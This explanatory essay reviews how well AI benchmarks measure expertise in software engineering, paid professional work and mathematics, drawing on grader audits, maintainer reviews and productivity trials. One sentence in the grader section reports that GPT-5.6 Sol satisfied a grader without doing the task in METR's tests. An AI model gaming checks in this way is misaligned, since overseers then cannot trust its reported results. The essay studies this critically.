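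Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. About 78% defined what they set out to measure, though nearly half of those definitions are contested. About 53% offered evidence of validity, and 32% compared results with a human baseline. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so readers of the others could not easily tell a real lead from luck. Bean and colleagues also show how a gap in coverage can go unnoticed. AIME, a mathematics competition that many developers use as a benchmark, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it does not predict how well the model handles large numbers.

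The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Code generation makes up just 5.7% of the sample, or about 25 benchmarks, and most of the tests developers now use for coding agents came later.

Those newer tests use more realistic tasks, but their main measure is still usually a pass rate. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examines the nine coding benchmarks that appear in the developers' own reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Only two of the nine, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, appear in all three reports. One of the researchers read the publications that introduced the benchmarks and recorded what each benchmark claimed to measure and how it was scored. This part of the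 study excluded FrontierSWE because its creators had published too little about it. The publications for only two of the other eight explicitly stated which ability was being tested, and the researcher had to infer it for the rest. Seven of the eight report a pass rate. The eighth has models build web applications and reports how many of a user's typical actions work.

A pass rate measures how often code does what the tests check. Berndt and colleagues point out that it does not show that a system can understand requirements, design a system's architecture, review code or maintain a program. For example, one agent might fix a bug by changing four lines, while another copies a 300-line function and alters the copy. Both would pass, but the next bug found in that function would have to be fixed in both copies.

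Two of the benchmarks try to catch differences of this kind. For FrontierCode, maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects, with criteria covering the quality of the agent's tests, whether it kept to what the task asked for, and whether it followed the project's conventions. Failing any criterion marked as blocking reduces the score to zero. SWE-Atlas also judges whether code will be easy to maintain. In both, though, a language model makes many of these judgements, and its assessments of maintainability may not match a maintainer's. Berndt and colleagues call for research on this. They describe their own study as preliminary and don't claim that any of the nine benchmarks is invalid.

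### Can the tests tell one ability from another?

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are named for. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks (17 of capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 of safety). They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, ranked the models on each benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. They dropped eight benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together or were distorted by formatting problems.

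If benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after, two reasoning tests should agree with each other more closely than either agrees with a knowledge test. Among the capabilities examined, only summarisation showed this pattern. Similarly, on single questions, one shared ability score predicted the models' answers to reasoning and knowledge questions about as well as two separate scores. The method can find a difference where one exists, since tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and tests of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones clearly needed separate scores.

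Among the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, using the same scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks' rankings about twice as strongly as testing the same concept. So two benchmarks may agree partly because both use a language model as the judge.

A little algebra shows why tests of different abilities can be so hard to tell apart. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses what statisticians call a latent factor model. In its simplest form, a model's standardised score on test *j* is

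*s*ⱼ = λⱼθ + εⱼ,

where θ is the ability, λⱼ is how strongly the test depends on it, and εⱼ is everything else that affects the score. Two tests of the same ability then have a correlation of λⱼλₖ. If they measure different abilities, and those abilities have a correlation of *r* across models, the tests have a correlation of *r*λⱼλₖ. With both λs at 0.8, two tests of one ability correlate at 0.64. If the models with the most knowledge are nearly always the best at reasoning too, so that *r* is 0.95, a reasoning test and a knowledge test correlate at 0.61. Nobody could reliably distinguish 0.64 from 0.61 with 53 models.

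Desai and colleagues' result means that a high score on a "reasoning" test is weak evidence of a separate reasoning skill. It doesn't show that the tests are badly made, because knowledge and reasoning may improve together as developers build stronger models. The researchers acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. The question is still open for coding agents, because the study excluded every task that takes more than one exchange with the model.

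### Graders that reject good work and accept bad work

A well-chosen task is useless if the grader gets the verdict wrong. OpenAI had already found tests in SWE-bench Verified that rejected correct repairs, and in July 2026 it reported a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro. By then the best reported score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, which then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the whole set. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task and classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken overall.

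The faults were of four main kinds:

- Overly strict tests insist on details that the description never mentions, so they reject working code.
- Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- Misleading prompts point the model towards behaviour that the tests do not want.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an unfinished repair can pass.

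Low coverage raises scores, while the other three faults lower them. The engineers named low coverage as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

It is possible to work out how much such faults limit the meaning of a score. Suppose that 30% of the tasks are broken and that the grader is right about all the others. If a model solves a share *q* of the sound tasks and passes a share *p* of the broken ones, its score is

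*s* = 0.7*q* + 0.3*p*, which gives *q* = (*s* − 0.3*p*) / 0.7.

With a score of 80.3%, *q*, the success rate on the sound tasks, is between 72% (if the model passed every broken task) and 100% (if it passed only about a third of them). With a score of 23.3%, *q* is between 0% and 33%. Success on the sound tasks therefore rose by at least 39 percentage points, whatever happened on the broken ones, though leaked solutions might account for some of that rise. A five-point lead, however, is only about 37 tasks, and could come entirely from the 200 or so broken ones.

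The top score is also suspiciously high. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. By the agents' count, only 531 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones, yet only about 30 tasks had low coverage as their main fault. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105 broken tasks, and about 69 had that fault. By either count, the model must have met a requirement that the task did not properly state in at least a couple of dozen passes. It may have guessed these requirements from the conventions of the surrounding code, or it may have seen the original solutions.

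The audit probably missed some faults, since nobody further examined the 445 tasks that passed the filter. It also applies to the tasks as they stood in July, and Berndt and colleagues cite a second version of the dataset, also from 2026.

A benchmark's tests can pass work that no employer would accept. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. One task asks for a program that uploads a file of users to a storage service. Six tests check that the program runs and puts a correctly formatted file in the right place, but none compares the contents with the original. The researchers wrote three faulty programs. One uploaded five dummy users, one uploaded only the first row, and one scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests, but failed when the researchers added a single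 check. In 13 of the 25 public tasks of this type, a result with altered data could pass. This doesn't show that any agent altered data, only that the tests allow it.

Agents sometimes satisfy a grader without doing the task, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. Testers therefore need to check how the agent reached its result in at least a sample of passing runs.

### Three tests built from paid work

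One way to broaden a benchmark's coverage is to draw its tasks from paid work. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Agents' Last Exam all do this, and their results differ widely.

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. On 220 of these, other members of the same occupation compared unlabeled results from a model and a professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

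Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) first tried grading the 240 freelance projects in *Remote Labor Index* with detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. Reviewers therefore judge each result as a whole and ask whether a reasonable client would accept it.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) made Agents' Last Exam with more than 250 experts, who submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks. Scripts do most of the grading, and an AI system passes a task only if it gets full marks.

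| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals' work in 44 occupations | Freelance projects in 23 categories | Experts' projects in 55 fields |
| Human time | 7 hours on average | 29 hours on average, median 11.5 | Days or weeks |
| Grader | Professionals comparing unlabelled results | Reviewers with the freelancer's work as reference | Mostly scripts |
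| Counts as success | Better than or as good as the professional's | Acceptable to a client and as good as the freelancer's | Full marks |
| Score | 47.6% | 41.3% | 24.0% |
| Model and date | Claude Opus 4.1, 2025 | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | GPT-5.5, 2026 |
| Measured by | OpenAI | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Team led by the University of California, Berkeley |

The scores come from different generations of models, which makes the gap between results on the tests hard to see. By October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had won or tied almost half of its comparisons on GDPval, but the best agent on the Remote Labor Index had succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

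Much of the gap comes from the kind of work each benchmark tests. GDPval tasks mainly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides. The Remote Labor Index has many projects in video, architecture, 3D modelling and audio. It leaves out back-end development, the part of software that users never see, because reviewers could not easily judge it on a web page. Its scores are therefore weak evidence for or against expertise in software engineering. Tasks in Agents' Last Exam often require specialist programs with graphical interfaces, which agents tend to avoid by writing scripts instead. Sun and colleagues attributed roughly three quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach.

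The graders also measure different things. On GDPval, ties count toward the score. If a share *t* of comparisons ended in a tie, a second professional exactly as good as the first would win half of the rest and score (1 + *t*)/2, or 55% with one tie in ten, so 47.6% is close to parity. On Agents' Last Exam, a single failed check can keep weeks' worth of work from passing. GPT-5.5 earned 64.7% of the available marks on the easiest group of tasks but full marks on only 38.1% of them. On the hardest group, it earned 11.2% of the marks and passed none of the tasks.

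Human graders also make errors. GDPval's professionals agreed with one another 71% of the time. That implies a wrong verdict in about 18% of comparisons, if each grader errs equally often in both directions and ties are ignored. A model that deserved to win 10% of the time would then appear to win about 24%, so grading errors inflate the scores of weak models. Appearance also affects scores. When OpenAI told GPT-5 to check its layouts and correct its formatting, among other things, its win rate rose by five percentage points. That is partly fair, since clients also dislike broken slides, but it is weak evidence of professional judgement.

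Scale Labs reports much higher agreement, 94.4%, among reviewers for the Remote Labor Index. But nearly every project failed when the index began, and two reviewers who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well reviewers agree on borderline work, and there must be much more of that work now that 41.3% of projects pass.

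Four models that have taken both of the harder tests come out in a different order on each. The scores on the Remote Labor Index come from The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*:

| Model | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 14.1% |

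GPT-5.5 ranks third on the other test and first on Agents' Last Exam. Its lead over Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam is only about three tasks, the models ran in different harnesses, and the comparison covers only four models. Still, GPT-5.5 clearly beats Claude Opus 4.8 on Agents' Last Exam and trails it on the other test, as one would expect if professional work is not a single ability. Results on engineering tasks are better evidence of engineering ability than an average over dozens of trades.

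All three tests also give the agent a complete brief. GDPval acknowledges that working out what the task is often takes effort in real life, and reports that models did worse with less context. The need to grade the results narrows the work further. Sun and colleagues would reject "design a role-playing game with monsters" because no script can assess whether the design is good. They would accept a task to reproduce an existing game, since a script can compare the result with the original, but the agent no longer has to design anything.

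Hua and colleagues distinguish limits in a benchmark's scope from faults in its grading. One GDPval task asks for a tool to assess the risks of applicants for government grants. In practice somebody would also have to approve the tool and file the records, but those steps are outside the benchmark's stated scope, so leaving them out only limits what people may conclude. It is a fault when a task or the benchmark's own description requires something and the grader ignores it, as with the uploaded users. OpenAI can fairly say that professionals judged Claude Opus 4.1's results as good as their peers' in nearly half of the comparisons, but it would need other evidence to say that the model could run a grants office.

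### The case for narrow tests

Realism makes grading harder. People must inspect the work of every new model on the Remote Labor Index, and a different group of reviewers might be stricter. A program that runs fixed tests produces the same result for the same code every time, and anyone with a copy can repeat the measurement. It is also easier to correct. OpenAI could count the faults in SWE-bench Pro because it could read the tests, and Hua and colleagues could repair one of APEX-SWE's graders with a single line. An expert's overall impression is much harder to audit, even with a written justification.

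Narrow tests are also good at ranking systems when the differences are large, because all the models face the same tasks and a fault that affects them equally doesn't change their order. The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% holds even under the worst assumptions about broken tasks, so the benchmark's flaws don't justify discarding the result.

Benchmark tasks can also show that an ability exists and where its limits are. If the grader is sound and the agent did not cheat, even one pass proves that the agent can do that task. A failure on a 29-hour project proves much less, because the agent may have done nearly all the work correctly and then saved the file in the wrong format. Scale Labs' breakdown of early SWE-bench Pro results showed that models did better in Go and Python than they typically did in JavaScript, and that success fell as repairs involved more files. That breakdown is more useful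 to a team deciding which jobs to give an agent than a single figure for all kinds of freelance work would be.

These arguments support a modest reading of a score, such as "resolves most well-described changes to existing code", but not a label like "software engineering capability". Larger tasks don't automatically justify such a label either. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark of office work for Epoch AI. They expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for even a high score to imply that AI could take over a whole profession. Their expectation is a claim of predictive validity, and checking it requires results from people who used the systems at work.

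## Have AI systems reached expert level in software engineering?

Software engineering offers more evidence from real work than most fields, because many projects publish every change they accept and companies track how their developers spend their time. It is also a job in which writing code is only one part. A professional engineer also has to:

- find out what users need, which may differ from what they ask for;
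- design a change so that it fits the rest of the program;
- review colleagues' code before it goes into use;
- maintain software for years while the systems around it change;
- answer for failures, which means finding the cause, repairing the damage and explaining it to the people affected.

Most coding benchmarks test only the writing.

### Scores on the newer tests

DeepSWE is one of the main successors to SWE-bench. It has 113 tasks from 91 active open-source projects in five programming languages, according to Berndt and colleagues. People wrote the tasks from scratch, so at its launch models could not have memorised published fixes. One task is to add a feature to a small programming language called ABS so that `value[start:end:step]` can select, for example, every third item of a list. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the task descriptions are brief and that solutions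 take about 5.5 times as many lines of code as those on SWE-bench Pro.

Datacurve, which made DeepSWE, ran the first tests in May 2026. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.5 led with 70%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, which had scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro, solved none of the tasks. Most of the later scores come from the companies that sell the models. InfoQ (2026) gives OpenAI's figures, Fame Systems' *Claude Fable 5.1 Tops the Benchmarks but Stays Expensive* (2026) and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) give Anthropic's, and LLM Reference, a site that records who ran each test, lists Meta's and Google's. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports a company's tests of other developers' models on its own benchmark.

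| Test | Model | Score | Measured by | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (113 tasks) | Muse Wonder | 78.8% | Meta | 2026 |
| | Gemini 4 Argon | 77.9% | Google DeepMind | October 2026 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | OpenAI | September 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (66 tasks) | GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | OpenAI | September 2026 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | Anthropic | September 2026 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (34 tasks) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.9% | Anthropic | November 2026 |
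| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3% | Anthropic | November 2026 |
| Real-SWE (10 tasks) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 38.8% | Specific Labs | September 2026 |

Small leads on these tests mean very little. Gemini 4 Argon leads GPT-6 Astra by about four tasks on DeepSWE, and GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by one or two tasks on Terminal-Bench. The scores may also be somewhat too high. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 74.2% on DeepSWE, but its score fell about 13 points on Lo and Lo's altered tasks.

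A general ranking is a poor guide to programming ability. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* but called it bad at software engineering. Their assessment is dated 26 November, nine days after OpenAI released the model.

Real-SWE has the most realistic setting of the four tests. Specific Labs licensed private code from companies and set tasks such as getting billing right, calculating taxes and migrating customers, often across several services. Agents have to work out each company's rules. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 38.8%, about half of what the leading models score on DeepSWE. The gap could be due to unfamiliar code, harder tasks or both. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so always solving one task rather than never solving it changes a model's score by ten points.

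Snorkel AI, another benchmark company, reports similar results on its Senior SWE-bench, where a solution must be correct and show a senior engineer's taste. Four models share the best score, 34.7%. But Snorkel says it builds benchmarks around tasks that today's agents fail, which helps keep the scores low.

None of these figures includes a human baseline. Comparing models with professional engineers requires the same people to judge work by both.

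### Would maintainers accept the code?

In a study published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, or proposed changes, for 95 issues. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and did not tell them who had written which change.

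For each change, the maintainers decided whether to accept it or request revisions, and gave their main reason if they did not accept it. They worked in GitHub, as they normally do, but the process differed in two ways. They could not run the projects' usual automatic checks because the code was old, so METR told them the changes had passed an automated grader. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI systems.

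The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although each had once been good enough to merge. They rated these changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, and METR concludes that personal judgement plays a part in the final decision, so the rejections don't show that a third of the human work was bad. A model that wrote code as well as the original contributors would also score about 68%, not 100%.

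METR corrects for this by dividing each score by the human result. All the human changes pass the automated grader, so the share of issues on which a model passes the grader stays the same. Maintainers would merge 68% of the human changes, so the share on which a model passes the grader and maintainers would also merge its change is divided by 0.68. A model that scores 34% on this second measure gets an adjusted score of 50%.

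Averaged over the five models, the gap between grader and maintainers is 34.9 percentage points before the correction and 24.2 after it. The underlying averages follow from these two figures:

*G* − *M* = 34.9 and *G* − *M*/0.68 = 24.2.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *M*(1/0.68 − 1) = 10.7, so *M* is about 23% and *G* about 58%. Out of every 100 issues, the models passed the tests on about 58. The maintainers would have merged about 23 of those changes, or about 33 after adjusting for the maintainers' strictness. METR summarizes the result by saying that roughly half of the test-passing changes were unfit to merge.

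The correction assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. If they also accepted 5% of the bad changes, the share of good ones would be (0.227 − 0.05) / (0.68 − 0.05), or 28% instead of 33%. On the other hand, they may have recognised some of the human changes, which are part of the projects they maintain. That would have raised the human acceptance rate and made the models look worse by comparison.

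The 68% is also uncertain, because it comes from only 47 changes, and METR's error margins leave this out. A rough 95% interval runs from 55% to 81%. At the lower end the gap would shrink to about 16 points, and at the upper end it would grow to about 30. So the size of the gap is doubtful, but its existence is not. It also appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. (Pytest and Sphinx each had only one reviewer, so the difference between them may come down to how strict two people are.)

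The reasons for rejection matter more to an employer than the average. Some changes passed the tests but did not fix the reported problem, and some broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The share of mergeable changes hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many failures were now due only to poor code quality rather than to failed tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

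The models' time horizons on these tasks are also shorter when maintainers judge the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon is about 50 minutes under the automated grader and about 8 minutes under maintainers. METR found only weak evidence that mergeable work improves more slowly than test scores. The difference was 9.6 points a year, but it fell to 4.1 and was not statistically significant when METR counted only models that had been the best of their time.

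METR does not conclude that the models could not produce mergeable work. Each model had one attempt and no reviewer feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their changes after review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. METR also used a single harness and a fifth of the benchmark's issues. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025.

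### Newer models and stricter criteria

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode, the benchmark whose tasks and criteria come from maintainers. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task. To check the criteria, each task's author tried to pass them with a deliberately wrong solution, then wrote a valid but unusual one to see whether it would fail.

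Unlike METR's study, FrontierCode also checks the tests the agent writes. These tests must fail on the unrepaired code, because a test that passes there can't detect the problem.

The criteria can catch faults that tests of a program's present behaviour would miss. In one task from a C++ project, the agent has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning the program prints. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for only the first line and wrote the rest directly to the standard error stream. The output on the screen is the same, but if someone later redirects warnings to a file, only the first line of each will end up there. A maintainer would want this fixed before merging.

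In June 2026 Cognition reported results on all 150 tasks, the hardest 100 and the hardest 50. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8%, 34.3% and 13.4% respectively. The best open-source model, Kimi K2.6, scored 37%, 16% and 3.8%. Because each set contains the next, Claude Opus 4.8's score on the easiest 50 tasks works out to (150 × 51.8 − 100 × 34.3) / 50, or about 87%.

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
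|---|---|---|
| Easiest 50 | about 87% | about 79% |
| Middle 50 | about 55% | about 28% |
| Hardest 50 | 13.4% | 3.8% |

The derived figures are approximate because Cognition reports each model at its best reasoning setting, which may differ between sets. If Cognition also ranked the tasks by how often models failed them, some of the spread was inevitable. Still, the 52% average combines tasks that the model nearly always does to the maintainers' standard with tasks that it nearly always gets wrong.

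A change that meets every blocking criterion can still lose marks for style, so the share of acceptable changes is at least as high as these scores. Newer models do better. The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on FrontierCode, presumably on the hardest 50 tasks, since Claude Opus 4.8 had already scored higher on the larger sets. Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's public ranking has since moved to version 2.0, whose scores it lists separately.

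FrontierCode is the closest thing to METR's study for 2026 models, but programs and a language model, rather than maintainers, apply its criteria to each new change. Lu and colleagues also report no human pass rate. Human contributors might well fail some of the criteria too, since METR's maintainers turned down a third of the changes that their own projects had merged.

In *The Northern Summer frontier models*, the engineer velimattiv (2026) gives coding agents a real work request from the backlog of a production system, then applies a copy of the team's review process and measures what it costs to get the feature merged. That cost is the right thing for an employer to measure, but one request can't show how often an agent succeeds. In a proper repeat of this test, maintainers would review a mix of human and AI changes without knowing which is which, and both the humans and the agents could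 revise their work after the first review.

### What happens in working teams

In the best-known experiment with working developers, METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI, but believed it had made them faster. METR says the slowdown surprised its researchers, because the best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. The maintainer study makes the slowdown a little less surprising, because developers still have to work on code that passes its tests but is not fit to merge.

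METR then started a new trial to see how things had changed, but couldn't complete it. According to *METR’s developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026), developers had come to rely on AI so much that they refused to work without it, which left the trial without a proper control group. METR considered the data unreliable, so posts claiming that the trial showed an 18% productivity gain are wrong.

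Developers' refusal to work without AI is weak evidence that it helps them, because the developers studied in 2025 thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. But if the developers who gain most from AI are the ones who refuse to work without it, a trial of those who remain will understate the benefit.

Michels and colleagues cite field experiments by Cui and colleagues in which developers with AI completed 26% more tasks a week. They also cite data from development teams in which time spent on code review rose by 441%.

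Both could be true of the same team, because faster writing can mean more work for reviewers. Suppose, for illustration, that a change used to take eight hours to write and one to review. If the review now takes 5.4 hours, writing time has to fall by more than 55%, to under 3.6 hours, before the team saves any time. Reviews may also take longer in total because there are more changes to review, or because changes wait longer for a reviewer.

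Michels and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree because they measured different kinds of code. They conjecture that AI brings real gains on new code, but that these shrink or reverse on mature programs, where a change must fit in with years of earlier decisions. METR's 19% slowdown fits this idea, but none of the studies they reviewed was designed to test it. They also warn that many bold claims did not hold up when re-examined later, and that developers' own estimates often differ from independent measurements.

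The trials measure whether people work faster with AI, not whether the AI system is an expert. A team might gain a lot from an assistant that no one would call an engineer, or lose time with a brilliant one because it has to check the output line by line. The review figures are more direct evidence about expertise, since a colleague whose work is reliable usually needs less checking over time.

### One person and a very large job

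Agents can also do jobs that used to take a whole team. Stripe, a payment company, says that Claude Fable 5 finished a migration in a 50-million-line codebase in one day. It estimates that a full team would have needed more than two months, according to The Decoder.

Migrations suit AI agents unusually well. The old program already defines what the new one must do, so nobody has to find out what users want, and engineers can check the result by comparing the two programs. Migrations also tend to involve many similar edits, so a job can be large without every step being hard. Two months of migration work is therefore not comparable to two months of designing a new payment system.

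Stripe's figure for the team is an estimate, because no team did the same job for comparison. To judge whether this was expert work, we would need to know who planned the migration, how many edits engineers checked or corrected, and how many faults were found in the following months. A customer's praise for a new model is not good evidence on any of these points.

Some developers have cut back their own part even further. Michels and colleagues describe Peter Steinberger, who ran about a hundred of OpenAI's Codex agents at once on a single program without stopping to read the code. His part was to supply tasks faster than the agents could finish them. In May 2026, three developers of the OpenClaw project had about a hundred agents review every pull request, issue and commit (a saved change to the code), and received a bill of $1,305,088.81 for 30 days. They defended it as the deliberate cost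 of a highly automated way of working. (Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, which gives him an interest in the matter.)

These cases show that one person can now direct an amount of programming that recently required a large team, but not how good the work is. A project that replaces human reviewers with agents loses the independent check that would show whether the agents' work is good.

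### A verdict on each part of the job

AI systems come closest to expert level at *writing a change*. When a change is well described and only modestly difficult, the best 2026 models usually produce code that meets a maintainer's criteria. They probably do this about as well as an ordinary professional contributor, though nobody has tested people on the same tasks under the same criteria. They are still unreliable on hard changes, and their results on private company code suggest that DeepSWE scores overstate what an employer can expect.

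The ability to find out what people want from software remains largely untested. FrontierCode's task descriptions are about a third as long as those of SWE-bench Pro, so the agent has to infer the rest of what the maintainer wants from the project's code. An engineer who talks to a customer may also discover that the request is a mistake, or that two departments want opposite things, and no score reported here measures that skill.

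A few tests measure *design* specifically. One of them, Snorkel's LibraryDesignBench, measures how well agents design libraries, which are collections of code for other programs to use. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 48.9%. The users in this test are other AI agents, so it does not show whether people would find the libraries clear. The split warnings in the C++ task are the kind of small design error that experienced engineers learn to avoid. The evidence suggests that AI systems' design ability is useful but uneven, and below that of a good senior engineer.

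Reviewing code requires noticing its faults, and Michels and colleagues found that the models were weak at this. Developers have been willing to hand reviews to OpenClaw's agents, but that isn't evidence that the agents review well. An agent can still be useful as an additional reviewer, because any fault it finds helps even if it misses others. An agent that approves changes alone must miss very few faults.

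There is not yet a good case for calling AI systems experts at *maintenance*, which requires understanding code that somebody else wrote, often long ago. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* tests this with technical questions about large programs, which an agent can answer only by running the software and following its logic through several files. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 45.4%, but the ranking does not include the models of autumn 2026. Berndt and colleagues want benchmarks to show how AI-written changes affect a program over the long term, which a test that ends when the code passes cannot do. Michels and colleagues report that code quality has already declined in large collections of code.

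*Answering for failures* takes more than skill. An agent may well find the cause of a crash faster than the engineer on duty, but a customer who has lost money needs a person or a company to take responsibility. Open-source projects are already writing rules about this. Linux kernel developers require contributors to label AI-assisted changes, and the Rust project bans "vibecoded" ones, which Michels and colleagues define as code whose developer checks that it runs but doesn't read it. Better models could reduce the need for such rules, but someone would still have to decide when a system is safe to release and deal with the consequences if it isn't.

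## Have AI systems reached expert level in science and mathematics?

Scientists, like software engineers, do several kinds of work. As students they answer questions with known answers. Later they try to solve unsolved problems, decide which problems deserve years of effort and, in the experimental sciences, make experiments work. AI systems now outscore specialists on questions with known answers and have solved some famous open problems in mathematics. There is much less evidence that they can choose good problems or do laboratory work.

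### Answering set questions

Models outscored human specialists on the science exam GPQA more than a year ago, and they have since reached the limit of what one of the hardest tests of this kind in mathematics can measure. That test, Epoch AI's FrontierMath, is a collection of original problems for testing the strongest models. Most have a final answer that a program can check, and Epoch keeps most of them private, according to the wiki systems-analysis.ru. The hardest level, Tier 4, started in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model at the time solved two or three of them, or about 5%.

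Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version of the benchmark in June 2026. Tier 4 of the corrected version has 43 problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on them in September (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the score as 98%), and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores can no longer be used to distinguish the strongest models.

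The errors make the two scores hard to compare, because early models may have lost marks for correct answers. But the errors can't explain most of the rise. If Tier 4 had the same share of faulty problems as the whole benchmark, about 21 of the original 50 were faulty. A model that had solved three problems and also deserved credit for all 21 would still have scored only 48%.

FrontierMath gives a model credit for the right number or formula without requiring a proof, but mathematicians do not publish results without one. Tier 4 has no human baseline, because the human teams that scored 35% worked on other FrontierMath problems.

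A project called First Proof tests AI systems in a way that is closer to how mathematicians judge one another's work. Adamczewski and Bloom describe its second round, for which mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research that they had solved with short proofs but whose solutions they had never published. Four AI systems wrote ordinary proofs in words and symbols, and a pool of thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 submissions as they would for a journal. The review was double-blind and covered novelty, clarity and citations as well as correctness. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received a passing grade.

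That figure takes the best of four systems, so any single system may have solved fewer. But ordinary research mathematicians prove results like these in their work, so the results are evidence about the level of expertise between olympiad medals and scientific revolutions, which the tiers in the *Nature* comment left out.

### Solving open problems

In September, Epoch published a set of 68 open problems, for which no answer key existed. Bloom chose them from the 652 that were still open on his website, including a problem only if a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each one is a conjecture stated in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The AI system has 72 hours and $300 to prove or disprove it.

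In the official run, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. It proved a conjecture about the prime factors of sums and disproved one about infinite graphs, at costs of $247 and $218. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

GPT-6 Astra also disproved Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931. The problem concerns sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which no two selections have the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Continuing to double gives a set whose largest member is 2^(*n*−1), or half of 2^*n*, and mathematicians had found sets that reduced this to about 0.22 × 2^*n*. Erdős conjectured that the largest member could not fall below some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. GPT-6 Astra proved that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest member below that fraction of 2^*n*. The solution cost $405, so it did not count towards the score.

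Epoch went on to make further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought the total to five:

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

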